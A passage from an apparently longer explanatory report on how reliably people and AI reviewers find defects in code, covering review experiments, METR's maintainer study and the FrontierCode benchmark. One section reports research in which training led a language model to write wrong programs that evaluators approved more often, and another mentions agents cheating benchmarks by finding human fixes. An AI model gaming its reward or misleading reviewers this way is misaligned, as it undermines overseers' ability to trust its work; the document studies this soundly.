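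The same pattern appears in real projects. In 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects, files listed later received fewer comments, even after the researchers controlled for the number of changed lines and for test files. The data can't show whether the later files also contained more undetected defects. Only 12 percent of the pull requests had any review comments from a person.

In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) studied real defects in Chromium OS, an operating system with more than 41.7 million lines of code. They compared 516 reviews in which reviewers caught a security defect with 374 in which they missed one. The table shows some of the kinds of defect that differed most clearly between the two groups.

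| Kind of security defect | Reviews that caught it | Reviews that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Failure to release memory or another resource | 71 | 4 |
| Faulty coordination of parallel tasks | 109 | 13 |
| Missing or faulty input check | 9 | 72 |
| Faulty access control | 8 | 58 |
| Use of a resource after its release | 3 | 62 |

These numbers are not detection rates either. The researchers found the caught defects by searching review comments for words such as "race", "overflow" and "leak", which probably made some kinds of caught defect easier to find than others. They found the missed defects in the project's records of repaired security bugs. Neither group includes defects that nobody has noticed.

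Still, the differences are large, and Paul and colleagues give a plausible reason for them. A reviewer can recognise a dangerous function from a single line, but to see that the program uses a resource after releasing it, the reviewer has to know what other parts of the code do, and those parts may not be in the change. The agent's SymPy patch that accepted imaginary coordinates was hard to judge by eye for the same reason.

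Reviewers were also more likely to miss a defect when the change touched more directories. They were more likely to catch one when the review took longer, when the author and reviewer had often reviewed each other's code, and when the change was meant to fix a bug. Surprisingly, people who had done more reviews missed more defects. They may have been busier or received harder changes, but the study does not establish the cause. The number of reviewers made no significant difference.

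### Does slower reading find more?

The evidence on how reading speed affects the number of defects found is weak. Akinola and Osofisan had 20 final-year students, all doing their first inspection, read a 156-line Java program for matrix calculations that was seeded with 18 defects. They took between 21 and 98 minutes, or about 445 to 95 lines an hour. The slowest reader found the most defects (61 percent), and the fastest was among those who found the fewest (22 percent). Across all 20, the published figures give a correlation of 0.67 between minutes spent and defects found.

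This doesn't prove that a fast reader would find more by slowing down, since keen or able students may read for longer and also notice more. Basili and Selby found no relation between time spent and the number of defects found, although their figures combine reading with testing. Neither experiment supports a specific limit on lines read per hour.

The students found 39 percent of the defects on average. They made 142 correct reports and 59 false ones, for a precision of 71 percent. Half of them had a checklist, which again did not help. When the researchers grouped the readers into notional teams, the checklist made no significant difference, but individuals with the checklist found 33 percent of the defects and those without it found 46 percent. The group without the checklist also spent more time reading, so the checklist may not have caused the lower score.

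### Small programs and student readers

Most reviewers work on much larger programs than the ones in these experiments. Basili and Selby's longest program had 365 lines. In the recent experiments, the researchers wrote changes that a reviewer could understand without seeing other code. Real changes often depend on other code, so reviewers probably find fewer context-dependent defects than the experiments suggest.

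Other conditions made the task harder than usual. Basili and Selby's programs contained no comments, and the participants had never seen them before. The volunteers in the online experiments would not have to maintain the code they approved. A colleague who knows the project and will have to maintain it may read more carefully and recognise more defects.

The early programs also had unusually many defects. Myers's had 15 in 63 statements, and the code that students read in Akinola and Osofisan's experiment had one for every nine lines. Finding defects gives readers good reason to keep looking, so reviewers may stop sooner in a project where most changes are sound. Experiments with so many defects cannot measure whether they do.

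Experiments with students do not necessarily underestimate detection rates. Across all three methods, Basili and Selby's two student groups found 55 and 40 percent of the defects and the professionals found 50 percent, although the groups did not all test the same programs. But reading did better than the other two methods only among the professionals, so an experiment with students could lead to the wrong choice of method.

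Participants in the online experiments were mostly working developers, and their detection rates varied even more. When the researchers didn't mention security, between 3 and 65 percent of participants found a given vulnerability. An average of these results would depend mainly on which defects the researchers chose to plant.

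## Is AI-written code harder to judge by reading?

The experiments on reviewers mostly used code written by people. If defects in AI-written code are harder to see, as many programmers suspect, reviewers would catch a smaller share of them than those experiments found. A direct test would give the same reviewers human-written and AI-written code with comparable defects and count how many they find in each. Researchers have mostly tested narrower questions, such as whether training can make a model's wrong code more convincing, or whether people judge code differently when they think an AI wrote it.

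### Reasons to expect a difference

A careless programmer often leaves signs of carelessness, such as a vague name or an outdated comment, and a reviewer who notices them can look harder at the surrounding lines. Language models write tidy names and confident comments whether or not the logic is right. The agent might have delivered the archive's faulty leap-year function like this:

```python
def is_leap(year):
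    """Return True if year is a leap year in the Gregorian calendar."""
    return year % 4 == 0
```

Faulty AI-written code can look careful, with a comment that describes what the function should do and no signs of haste. Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, attributes this to how language models generate code. They produce probable text, so even their faulty code tends to look plausible.

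Better AI models may also write code that is harder to judge by reading, even if its style isn't misleading, because the defects that remain may be harder to spot. Iyengar's results suggested that such defects are harder for tests to catch.

Reviewers of AI-written code also lose a source of information about intent. A colleague can usually remember why a line is there, but an agent's explanation may not match the code. This uncertainty can make reviewers more alert. A game developer in an experiment on AI labels said that strangely complex code probably has a reason behind it if a person wrote it, but just looks strange if an AI did.

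Spinellis mainly argues that writing code forces people to understand it, but approving it does not. Someone who changes an unfamiliar program by hand has to work out how it functions, or the change will probably fail. Someone who approves an agent's patch after the tests pass can wrongly believe they understand it, and nothing in the process will reveal the mistake. He cites psychological research on the "illusion of explanatory depth", in which students overestimated how well they understood devices such as sewing machines and photocopiers. He also cites automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestions without enough checking.

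The psychological studies he cites did not involve code review. Reviewers can also approve a human colleague's patch without understanding it, though the colleague normally does understand it. The argument therefore gives a good reason to fear that nobody understands an agent's code, but a weaker reason to think that its defects are harder to see.

### When training rewards code that looks right

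Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. If people sometimes approve wrong answers, the model may learn to produce wrong answers that they approve. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks, one of them programming.

The researchers used a small model, now long out of date, and problems from APPS, a benchmark of difficult programming exercises. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem, 34 on average. The researchers did not have enough human ratings of programs to train on, so they instead rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two simplest APPS tests. They based this substitute on a pilot study in which people had judged programs by writing two or three simple tests for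 each.

Ten students with experience in Python then judged programs the model wrote before and after this training, without knowing which were which. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Training raised the share of programs they approved by 14.3 percentage points but barely changed the share that were correct. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, the students approved 29.6 percent of the earlier programs and 47.9 percent of the later ones. They spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so reduced effort does not explain the higher approval rate.

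Wen and colleagues found several reasons for the extra mistakes. The programs written after the training were harder to read, with more complicated branching and fewer small helper functions, so the students relied more on tests. The tests were also less effective, because wrong programs had typically failed the first test a student wrote before the training but could pass all three to five afterward. The later programs also contained fewer of the bugs that students looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

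The rise in wrong approvals therefore reflects the students' testing as well as their reading. The training had rewarded passing simple tests, which were the kind the students wrote. When the researchers rewarded the model only for passing all the APPS tests, more of its programs were correct and wrong approvals rose much less.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that faults in the training setup may explain much of the effect. The setup cut off the text of about a third of the programming problems, so the model sometimes could not see the whole task. It also limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code. For the original paper's other task, answering questions about long stories, they fixed similar faults and switched to a newer model. Training then made the answers more accurate,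 and they found no sign that the model was gaming its reward. They did not retrain the programming model or repeat the human evaluation.

Even if this criticism is right, the students still approved almost half of one set of wrong programs and a much smaller share of another. The criticism casts doubt on whether ordinary training produces programs like the first set. Both sets were AI-written, so the experiment shows that some wrong AI-written code is more convincing than other wrong AI-written code. It doesn't show how either set compares with wrong code written by people.

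### Making it easier to run the code

If reading is unreliable, a tool that makes a program's behaviour easier to see should help people judge the program. Two small experiments with older models tested this.

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, studied a system called TiCoder, which asks the user about a few tests before it shows any code. They gave 15 programmers three short tasks. For each task there were five candidate programs, four of them wrong, and participants had 15 minutes to decide which one, if any, was correct. Each participant worked once under each of these conditions:

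- They saw all five programs and no tests.
- They saw two AI-written tests and said whether a correct program should pass each one. The system then removed the programs that disagreed with their answers.
- They saw the inputs of the same two tests and supplied the expected results themselves. The system again removed the programs that disagreed.

Average correctness was 40 percent without the tests, 84 percent when participants judged complete tests, and 64 percent when they supplied the results. Only the difference between 40 and 84 percent was statistically significant. Participants found the work less demanding with either kind of test and were no slower.

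All participants could run the programs, so the experiment does not compare reading with running. Some of those without the tests ran the programs and still could not find an input that exposed the defect. The tests also shortened the list to three or four programs if participants answered correctly, which would raise the chance of a random guess succeeding from 20 percent to between 25 and 33 percent. That probably accounts for only a small part of the gain.

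People scored lower when they had to supply the results themselves, which is an example of the oracle problem. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw the complete test agreed with it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3. When they did, the system removed every correct program, because correct programs return 0. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have accepted the 3 if the AI system had suggested it.

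*Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) studied a tool that needs no tests. In live programming, the editor runs the code continuously and shows each variable's value beside the line that sets it. Eight participants used such an editor, and nine used one where they had to press a button to run the code and add print statements to see intermediate values. Both groups had ten minutes per task to judge five AI-written programs.

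One task was to find the most frequent pair of adjacent letters in a text, choosing the alphabetically first pair in a tie. All five programs were wrong, but three people in the group without live values accepted a program that handled ties incorrectly. One of them had not run it. The other two had tested only one program on the example provided, and did not notice that two pairs were tied. One of these two also relied on a code comment that wrongly described the program as resolving ties alphabetically.

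On the other task, which involved a library for data tables, three people without the live display ran out of time before they had finished judging the programs. All six failures across the two tasks occurred without the display, but the groups were tiny, and on each task a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in five. A firmer result is that on the data-table task people with the display spent 14 percent of their time in the panel that listed the programs, compared with 30 percent for the others. They made no more mistakes, even though they read less there.

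Both tools probably help because they make it easier to find out what a program does. They would help with human-written code too, and neither experiment included any for comparison.

### Identical code with different labels

Reviewers might also read AI-written code more or less carefully because they know an AI wrote it. Researchers test this by showing people the same code with different labels. This isolates the effect of the label, but it cannot show whether an AI system's defects are harder to see, because the defects are the same under both labels.

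In a 2020 experiment by Huang and colleagues, which predates today's coding agents, students accepted patches less often when a label named a machine as the author. In a 2024 laboratory study by Tang and colleagues, 28 participants checked and repaired AI-written code. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that people could not reliably recognise machine-written code without help. Rahman, Alam and colleagues report in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) that those who knew the code's origin put more effort into some kinds of checking and performed better.

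Of the recent label experiments, *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) comes closest to measuring whether reviewers make the right decision. In it, 385 participants accepted or rejected a proposed code revision. The researchers varied whether the revision was correct, whether the code was simple or complex, and whether the label named a human or an AI system as the source. Participants accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect, either overall or in combination with complexity.

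This fits the result from Wen and colleagues, who found that the more convincing wrong programs were also more complicated. If agents tend to write needlessly complex code, reviewers will miss more of its defects, but they should have the same trouble with equally complex code written by a person.

Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, used an eye tracker to record how 32 software practitioners reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code before AI coding assistants were common, but for each participant the researchers marked some passages as AI-generated and added an invented prompt. Participants looked at a passage for longer when it was marked as AI-generated. For one 25-line passage, they looked about 15 seconds, or 60 percent, longer.

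Many participants said they reviewed code more thoroughly when it was labelled as AI-written. The eye-tracking recordings only partly support this. The eye makes shorter jumps in close reading than in skimming, but the length of the jumps did not change with the label. Twelve participants said they looked for different things in labelled code. Those who trusted AI focused more on style and consistency, while those who didn't trust it focused more on the logic.

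Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files but deliberately did not measure how many the participants found. In an earlier study they cite, people who looked at faulty code for longer found more bugs, so more time may mean more defects found. It could equally mean that the label puzzled people. In another study they cite, by Bertram and colleagues, reviewers shifted their attention from the code to the tests when they believed a machine had written a patch. A reviewer who does this depends more on the quality of the tests.

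### The Microsoft experiment

The largest of these experiments took place at Microsoft, where almost all the participants already used AI to write code. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, had 447 software engineers review the same four pieces of code, for 1,788 reviews in total. (This is not the Butler of Butler and Finelli.) Reviewers saw each piece of code with a note on whether its author had used AI to help generate it and with the author's job title, either Level 1 (junior) or Principal (senior). The researchers assigned the note and the title at random.

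The AI label had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or its author. For the author's competence, the estimated difference was 0.03 standard deviations, with an uncertainty range from a penalty of 0.13 to a benefit of 0.06. This range excludes a penalty as large as the one Gai and colleagues found at a Chinese technology company. That penalty came almost entirely from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves.

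The author's job title did affect ratings. Engineers rated identical code as better in quality, more readable and more secure when a Principal engineer had supposedly written it, and rated the author as more competent by 0.18 standard deviations. The effect is small, but the title gave no information about the code. Reviewers evidently let what they know about an author affect how they judge the code.

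Butler and colleagues measured opinions of the code, not how many defects participants found. Three of the four pieces of code contained between two and four seeded bugs, yet some participants left no comments on them, so the researchers required at least one comment from later participants. Neither label changed the number of comments, but a comment need not concern a bug. An engineer could also rate the code as poor without finding a specific defect.

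The result may not apply to pull requests from coding agents. The label described AI as a tool that a named engineer had used, so a person remained responsible for the code. The researchers also did not check whether each participant had noticed the label. Some clearly had, since 28 of 238 written responses about labelled code mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 about unlabelled code. If many others missed it, the experiment would underestimate the label's effect.

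### What reviewers say they do

Survey results are less neutral. Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries the same questions about pull requests written mainly by people and those written mainly by AI systems. About four fifths of the respondents had reviewed at least ten pull requests written mainly by AI.

| Reported by reviewers | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
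| High or very high initial trust in the code | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Approve mainly after reasoning through the critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Block a change if they cannot verify part of it in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Run or inspect tests to verify complicated logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| Ask the author, or the person who prompted the AI, to clarify | 70.9% | 50.0% |
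| Rewrite part of the logic to check it | 11.1% | 20.5% |

More reviewers said they look at the tests when a change is AI-written than when it is human-written, but fewer said those tests are enough for approval, and some complained that AI-written tests are superficial. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), another survey, found that reviewers were also less willing to accept AI-written revisions without an explanation, even when the automated checks had passed.

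Rahman and colleagues also asked what makes AI-written changes harder to approve. Of the 225 people who answered, 158 described them as harder. The most common reason, given by 40.5 percent of those 158, was that the code might not fit the rest of the project or its unwritten rules. About 30 percent mentioned code that looks right but is wrong, and a similar share mentioned unclear intent. The question implied that AI-written changes are harder to approve, so the 158 answers are not good evidence of how many reviewers would have said so unprompted.

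The survey and the label experiments can both be right. Real AI-written pull requests may be larger, fit the project less well and have no author who can answer questions. The experiments removed these differences by keeping the code the same. But people may also overestimate how strict they are. Participants in Khojah and colleagues' study said they read more closely, but the eye tracker did not confirm this, and the survey has no record of behaviour to check its answers against.

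Many people also seem not to read AI-written code closely. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 people, only 25 percent said they read every line of AI-generated code thoroughly before running it. All but one had at some time accepted AI-written code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Those who reported reading more carefully also reported fewer such cases (correlation −0.53). Careful reading may prevent bad approvals, but people who consider themselves careful may also remember fewer mistakes or work on easier code.

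### The missing comparison

None of these studies establishes that people find a smaller share of the defects in AI-written code than in human-written code. To find out, researchers would have to match the two kinds of code for size, complexity and type of defect, hide who wrote it, and score reviewers on the defects they identify. They could then label the code's origin to see whether knowing it changes the result. Some of the data may already exist, because the files used by Khojah and colleagues and most of the code used by Butler and colleagues contained planted faults. Comparing the reviewers' comments with those faults would give a detection rate for each label.

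Without such a comparison, the detection rates for human-written code remain the best available guide, and nobody knows how inaccurate they are for an agent's code. There is a stronger case for helping reviewers work out what code does when it runs. Participants in the TiCoder experiment judged programs much better when they had a couple of well-chosen tests, and this benefit does not depend on AI-written code being unusually hard to read.

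## What do reviewers find in code that has already passed its tests?

Reviewers usually read an agent's pull request after its tests have passed. The tests have already caught the defects they can catch, so the useful measure is how many of the remaining defects a reader finds. Most experiments on reviewers don't measure this, because they count every seeded defect, including those a test would have exposed. The closest evidence from real projects is a study METR published in March 2026, although it recorded verdicts on whole patches, not whether reviewers found individual defects.

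### METR's study of maintainers

METR had four active maintainers, the people who decide what enters a project's main code, review 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified. Two of the maintainers worked on scikit-learn, one on Pytest and one on Sphinx. The published sample sizes imply that 265 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The other 31 had failed, and METR used them to check whether good patches were failing the tests.

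The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and did not know who had written each patch. METR told them that the patches had passed an automated check built from tests. It also asked them to ignore whether a patch included its own tests, an instruction that favoured the agents. The maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes, gave their main reason, and estimated how close the patch was to being ready to merge.

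The reviewers also examined 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68 percent of them. METR therefore expressed each model's acceptance rate as a percentage of this human baseline, so a model with 34 percent of its patches accepted would score 50 percent.

After this adjustment, the acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test pass rate. Both rates are shares of all attempts, and METR counted attempts that failed the tests as rejected. About 56 percent of attempts passed, so a gap of 24 points means a little over 40 percent of the passing patches would not be merged. METR describes this as roughly half. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points, and the maintainers accepted between a third and a half of the passing patches.

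The study has several limits:

- The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025, and current models may do better. METR found weak evidence that acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer significant when it included only the best model of each period.
- The agents had one attempt and no feedback. The human authors had usually been able to revise their patches after a review, so the study is not a fair contest between people and AI. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems.
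- The maintainers had no live test results or automatic style checks, because the patches applied to old versions of the projects.

### How consistent are reviewers?

The maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had accepted. On average, they rated the human patches 90 percent ready, so much of the disagreement was probably about final details.

Some of these rejections may have been justified. Project standards change, and a merged patch can contain a defect that its first reviewer missed. The study's design doesn't separate these explanations from disagreement between reviewers. In scikit-learn, for example, METR divided the patches between the two maintainers instead of asking both to judge each one.

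The gap between test results and maintainers' judgments also varied by project. After adjustment, it was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for Pytest. Sphinx and Pytest had one reviewer each, so there is no way to tell whether Pytest has higher standards or METR recruited a stricter reviewer.

The baseline is uncertain because it rests on 47 patches. Sampling error alone could put the true figure between about 55 and 81 percent, and METR's error ranges do not account for this. Across that range, the adjusted share of passing patches that would not be merged runs from about a third to just over half. METR's finding that tests overstate acceptance still holds, but "half" is a rough figure.

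A reviewer can reject many submissions without being good at finding defects. In the earlier example of 1,000 submissions, 650 passed their tests, and of those 570 were correct and 80 were wrong. Suppose a reviewer sends back half of the wrong ones, but also 32 percent of the correct ones for other reasons. The reviewer accepts 388 correct submissions and 40 wrong ones, so the share that is correct rises only from 88 to 91 percent. The other 182 correct submissions go back for more work, which may make the code easier to maintain but doesn't remove a defect.

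### How many of the rejections were for defects?

METR's maintainers could give three main reasons for rejecting a patch. Two of them describe defects. "Core functionality" meant that the patch did not resolve the issue or had bugs, and "breaks other code" meant that it damaged something else. The third, "code quality", covered mostly matters of style, such as verbose code or a failure to follow the project's conventions.

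METR charts these reasons for rejection by model, but its text doesn't give their overall shares. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that basic functional errors accounted for "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections. In LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026), Simon Ritter of the software company Azul points out that maintainers rarely cited damage to other code as the reason for a rejection.

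Wang and colleagues found that 11 to 31 percent of passing patches on the same benchmark were wrong, while METR's maintainers rejected about 62 percent of passing patches before the adjustment. If both sets had the same share of wrong patches and the maintainers caught every wrong one, defects would explain between about a sixth and a half of the rejections, or less if the maintainers missed some. This estimate is rough because the agents and the mix of projects differed, but it suggests that far fewer than half of passing patches are defective, even though maintainers would reject about half.

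The mix of reasons also varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more functional faults in its passing patches. More of Claude Opus 4's failures were only about code quality, which is mainly where Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved. GPT-5 did substantially worse on code quality than the Claude models.

The study doesn't give a detection rate for the maintainers. METR did not plant any defects, so nobody knows how many defects were in the patches the maintainers accepted. The study also reports no tests to confirm the maintainers' functional complaints, some of which may have been mistaken.

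### An earlier comparison on larger changes

METR published a smaller comparison using longer tasks in August 2025. The human patches averaged more than 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in the later study. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from the JavaScript library stdlib-js and the Python property-based testing tool Hypothesis. It passed the human developers' tests, which it could not see, in 38 percent of its runs.

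METR's staff then examined one patch for each of 15 issues. Four of the patches had passed the tests, but none of the 15 was ready to merge.

| Problem | Patches that passed (4) | Patches that failed (11) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
| Too few tests | 100% | 91% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting or similar errors | 75% | 73% |
| Other quality problems | 50% | 64% |

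The tests separated the patches that worked from those that didn't, but gave almost no information about other problems. Only one of the four passing patches had a functional fault, though four patches are far too few to estimate a rate. METR's reviewers guessed that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make a passing patch ready, while the original developers took an average of 1.3 hours per task.

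One of the passing patches added a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji made of several characters. METR judged it functionally identical to the human version, but it was longer, checked its inputs unnecessarily, and counted the characters itself although the library already had a function for that. It also contained a line that can never run, because the line handles a count of zero and the function always adds one to the count. These are good reasons for a reviewer to send the patch back, although none of them is a defect.

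Another patch added a function that runs a given operation on every item in a list. The agent's version skipped empty positions in some lists, while the human version passed them to the operation. METR could not say which behaviour was right, because the instructions didn't specify how to handle empty positions and the tests didn't cover them. In such cases a reviewer can notice a difference that the tests miss and still be unable to tell whether it is a defect.

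### FrontierCode turns a maintainer's judgement into checks

Maintainers take a long time to read every patch, and the same patch may get a different verdict next time. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark designed to avoid both problems. Cognition, which published it, sells a coding agent called Devin and so has a commercial interest in how people measure such agents.

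More than 20 open-source developers wrote the original 150 tasks, based on 36 projects that they maintain, and spent over 40 hours on each. For every task, the maintainer wrote down what a patch needs before it can be merged, and the benchmark applies these criteria automatically:

| What the maintainer wants to know | How the benchmark checks it |
|---|---|
| Does the patch solve the problem? | It runs tests that the agent has not seen. |
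| Does the patch break anything or violate basic style rules? | It runs the project's own commands for building and checking the code. |
| Would the agent's tests have caught the problem? | It runs them on the unfixed code, where they must fail. |
| Does the patch leave unrelated code alone? | It limits which files and how many lines may change. |
| Is the code readable and in keeping with the project? | A language model compares the patch with the maintainer's written criterion. |

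Running an agent's tests on the unfixed code reveals which tests pass even without the fix. Suppose an agent repairs a leap-year function that wrongly counts 1900 as a leap year, and adds a test for 2024. That test would have passed before the repair, so it is no evidence that the century rule now works. A test for 1900 would be better evidence because it would have failed before the repair. The check is weaker when the agent adds a new function, because any test that calls the function fails on the old code, where the function doesn't exist.

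The benchmark is also designed not to reject good patches just for using a different name from the human fix, as the Pylint tests that required `get_annotation` did. On complex tasks, a language model can adapt the tests to the agent's names before they run. While preparing a task, its author tries to get a deliberately wrong solution to pass and writes a correct alternative to see whether the criteria reject it.

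Some criteria are blockers, meaning the maintainer would insist on them before merging. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, the other criteria, such as readability, also affect its score.

A blocker need not concern a defect. One task asks the agent to add a function called `LOG_WARNING` to a C++ program and use it wherever the program prints a warning. The function adds the prefix "warning:" and sends the text to standard error, the channel for error messages. Some warnings run over several lines. The maintainer wants the whole message to go through the new function, as in the first version here:

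```cpp
// Meets the criterion
LOG_WARNING() << "The date is missing.\n"
              << "The record was skipped.\n";

// Fails the criterion
LOG_WARNING() << "The date is missing.\n";
std::cerr << "The record was skipped.\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote code like the second version, which sends the later lines straight to standard error. Both versions print the same text, so no test of the output can distinguish them. But if someone later changes `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, the second version will split each message between the file and the screen. The maintainer therefore has a sensible reason to reject it, even though it works correctly on every input today.

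Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published on 27 October, introduced larger tasks from more projects, with 43 percent more blocking criteria. It also put more weight on requirements that an agent should infer. For example, if the archive's date check is wrong both when staff add a record and when they edit one, an agent told about only one of these errors should fix both, because fixing only the reported one leaves a defect.

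| Model | Version 2.0 score | Version 1.1 score | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

These scores predate Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced on 9 November. They are not acceptance rates, because a patch that clears every blocker can still lose points on the other criteria. Opus 5.5 must therefore have cleared all the blockers in at least 45.5 percent of its attempts, and possibly in many more. The scores also do not measure how many patches contained defects, because a failure like the one with `LOG_WARNING` counts as much as a program that crashes.

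Cheating can also affect the scores, because the projects are open source and an agent with internet access might find the human fix. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* reports that version 1.1 gives zero to any run that consulted a source containing the fix. Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* applies a similar rule in its own implementation of version 2.0, which has 132 tasks and three attempts at each. This implementation provides an outside check on how Cognition runs the benchmark, but it still uses Cognition's tasks and criteria.

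When they introduced FrontierCode, Lu and colleagues planned to keep its tasks private so that future models could not learn the answers. Keeping the tasks private also makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the criteria are fair. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that every leaderboard should publish an audit trail, including any hidden requirements that its tests assume.

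Written criteria make verdicts more repeatable, but a maintainer's preference can still be wrong. They can also improve on the original review. In 80 percent of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the patch the project merged, and Cognition's audits often found subtle edge cases in the merged code. This is another reason not to treat every rejection of a human patch in METR's study as noise.

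### How much does reading add to testing?

Suppose a program contains 100 defects. The tests miss 30 of them, and a reader would miss 50 of the 100. If the reader is as likely to miss a defect that the tests missed as any other, the reader misses half of the 30, so 15 defects get past both checks.

But the defects that the tests missed may be harder to see. If the reader misses 80 percent of those, 24 get past both checks. Reading then removes only six of the 30 defects that survived the tests, although the reader's overall detection rate is still 50 percent:

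| | Reader finds | Reader misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests find | 44 | 26 | 70 |
| Tests miss | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The share of defects that both the tests and the reader miss equals the share the tests miss, multiplied by the share of those that the reader also misses. With the same overall rates, the number missed by both could be anything from zero to all 30. A reader's average detection rate is therefore not enough to work out how much reading adds to testing.

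The result depends on whether the defects that tests tend to miss are also hard for a reader to find. Suppose half of the 100 defects are easy to find and half are hard. The tests miss 10 percent of the easy ones and 50 percent of the hard ones, while the reader misses 20 and 80 percent. Overall, the tests still miss 30 defects and the reader 50. Even if their misses are otherwise unrelated, both miss one easy defect and 20 hard ones, for a total of 21.

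Now suppose the tests and the reader are good at finding different defects. The tests miss 50 percent of the defects in one half and 10 percent in the other, while the reader misses 20 percent in the first half and 80 percent in the second. The overall miss rates are still 30 percent for the tests and 50 percent for the reader, but only nine defects get past both. The reader finds 21 of the 30 defects that the tests missed, compared with nine in the previous case.

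Code reading and testing complement each other for some kinds of defect. Basili and Selby's participants found more interface defects by reading and more control defects by testing. But a requirement that nobody wrote down is likely to be missing from the tests and overlooked by the reader. In the experiment by Braz and colleagues, for example, only one of 33 reviewers noticed a password in an error log when the instructions did not mention security. A test suite that checks only whether users can register would miss it too.

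METR's data cannot show how much the defects missed by reviewers overlap with those missed by tests, because nobody knows which of the accepted patches were wrong. A study could give maintainers a mix of correct patches and patches that passed their tests but were shown to be wrong with the help of a tool such as PatchDiff. The share of wrong patches that maintainers accepted because they didn't notice the fault would be the number missing from the calculation.

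### Does a green result make readers less careful?

A reader's miss rate could also rise from 50 to 80 percent because seeing that the tests passed makes them relax. The total would be the same 24 missed defects, so it cannot show on its own whether the defects were hard to see or the reader was less careful.

METR's maintainers requested changes to more than half of the patches they reviewed, even though they knew the patches had passed an automated check. This does not fit very well with Monperrus's claim that people approve code because its tests passed. But METR paid the maintainers by the hour, with a bonus if other maintainers rated their reviews highly, and they knew they were in a study, so someone with a queue of 27 pull requests may behave differently.

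METR also told all the maintainers about the tests, and Braz and colleagues asked everyone in their experiment to assume that the tests had passed, so neither study had a comparison group without this information. To measure how this information affects reviews, researchers would have to give reviewers identical code with defects that the tests miss, and tell a randomly chosen half of them that the tests had passed.

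Reviewers could reasonably spend less effort on code that has passed its tests. If the tests have removed 70 of 100 defects, an hour of equally careful reading will probably find fewer than it would have before, and reviewers may have better uses for the time. Skipping only what the tests have really checked does no harm. But if reviewers read everything less carefully, each ten-percentage-point rise in their miss rate for the 30 remaining defects lets three more through.

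## Can AI reviewers do the reading?

If people skim code because its tests have passed, a project can give the reading to a second AI system. An AI reviewer reads a proposed change and comments on it, unlike the verifiers in Sion and April's experiment, which wrote tests. Its usefulness depends on its detection rate and its precision. Precision matters more for an AI reviewer than for a human one, because an AI system can easily produce any number of comments that people then have to check.

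### How an AI reviewer works

The simplest AI reviewer receives only the changed lines. It can miss faults whose explanation lies elsewhere in the project, as in the SymPy patch that accepted imaginary coordinates. Newer reviewers look at the rest of the project first. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, describe how a popular commercial reviewer called CodeRabbit does this:

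1. It copies the project and maps which parts of the code depend on which.
2. It runs more than 25 conventional tools that scan code for suspicious patterns.
3. It collects related issues and the feedback developers gave in earlier reviews, and it can look up documentation on the web.
4. It combines this information with the change and attaches comments to particular lines, sometimes with a proposed fix.

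Some reviewers can also run the code, which removes one of the main weaknesses of reading. A reviewer of the archive's invoice function could call `fee(50)` and see that it returns 2. To recognize the defect, it would still need the rule that half a cent rounds up and a reason to check that line.

### The cost of false alarms

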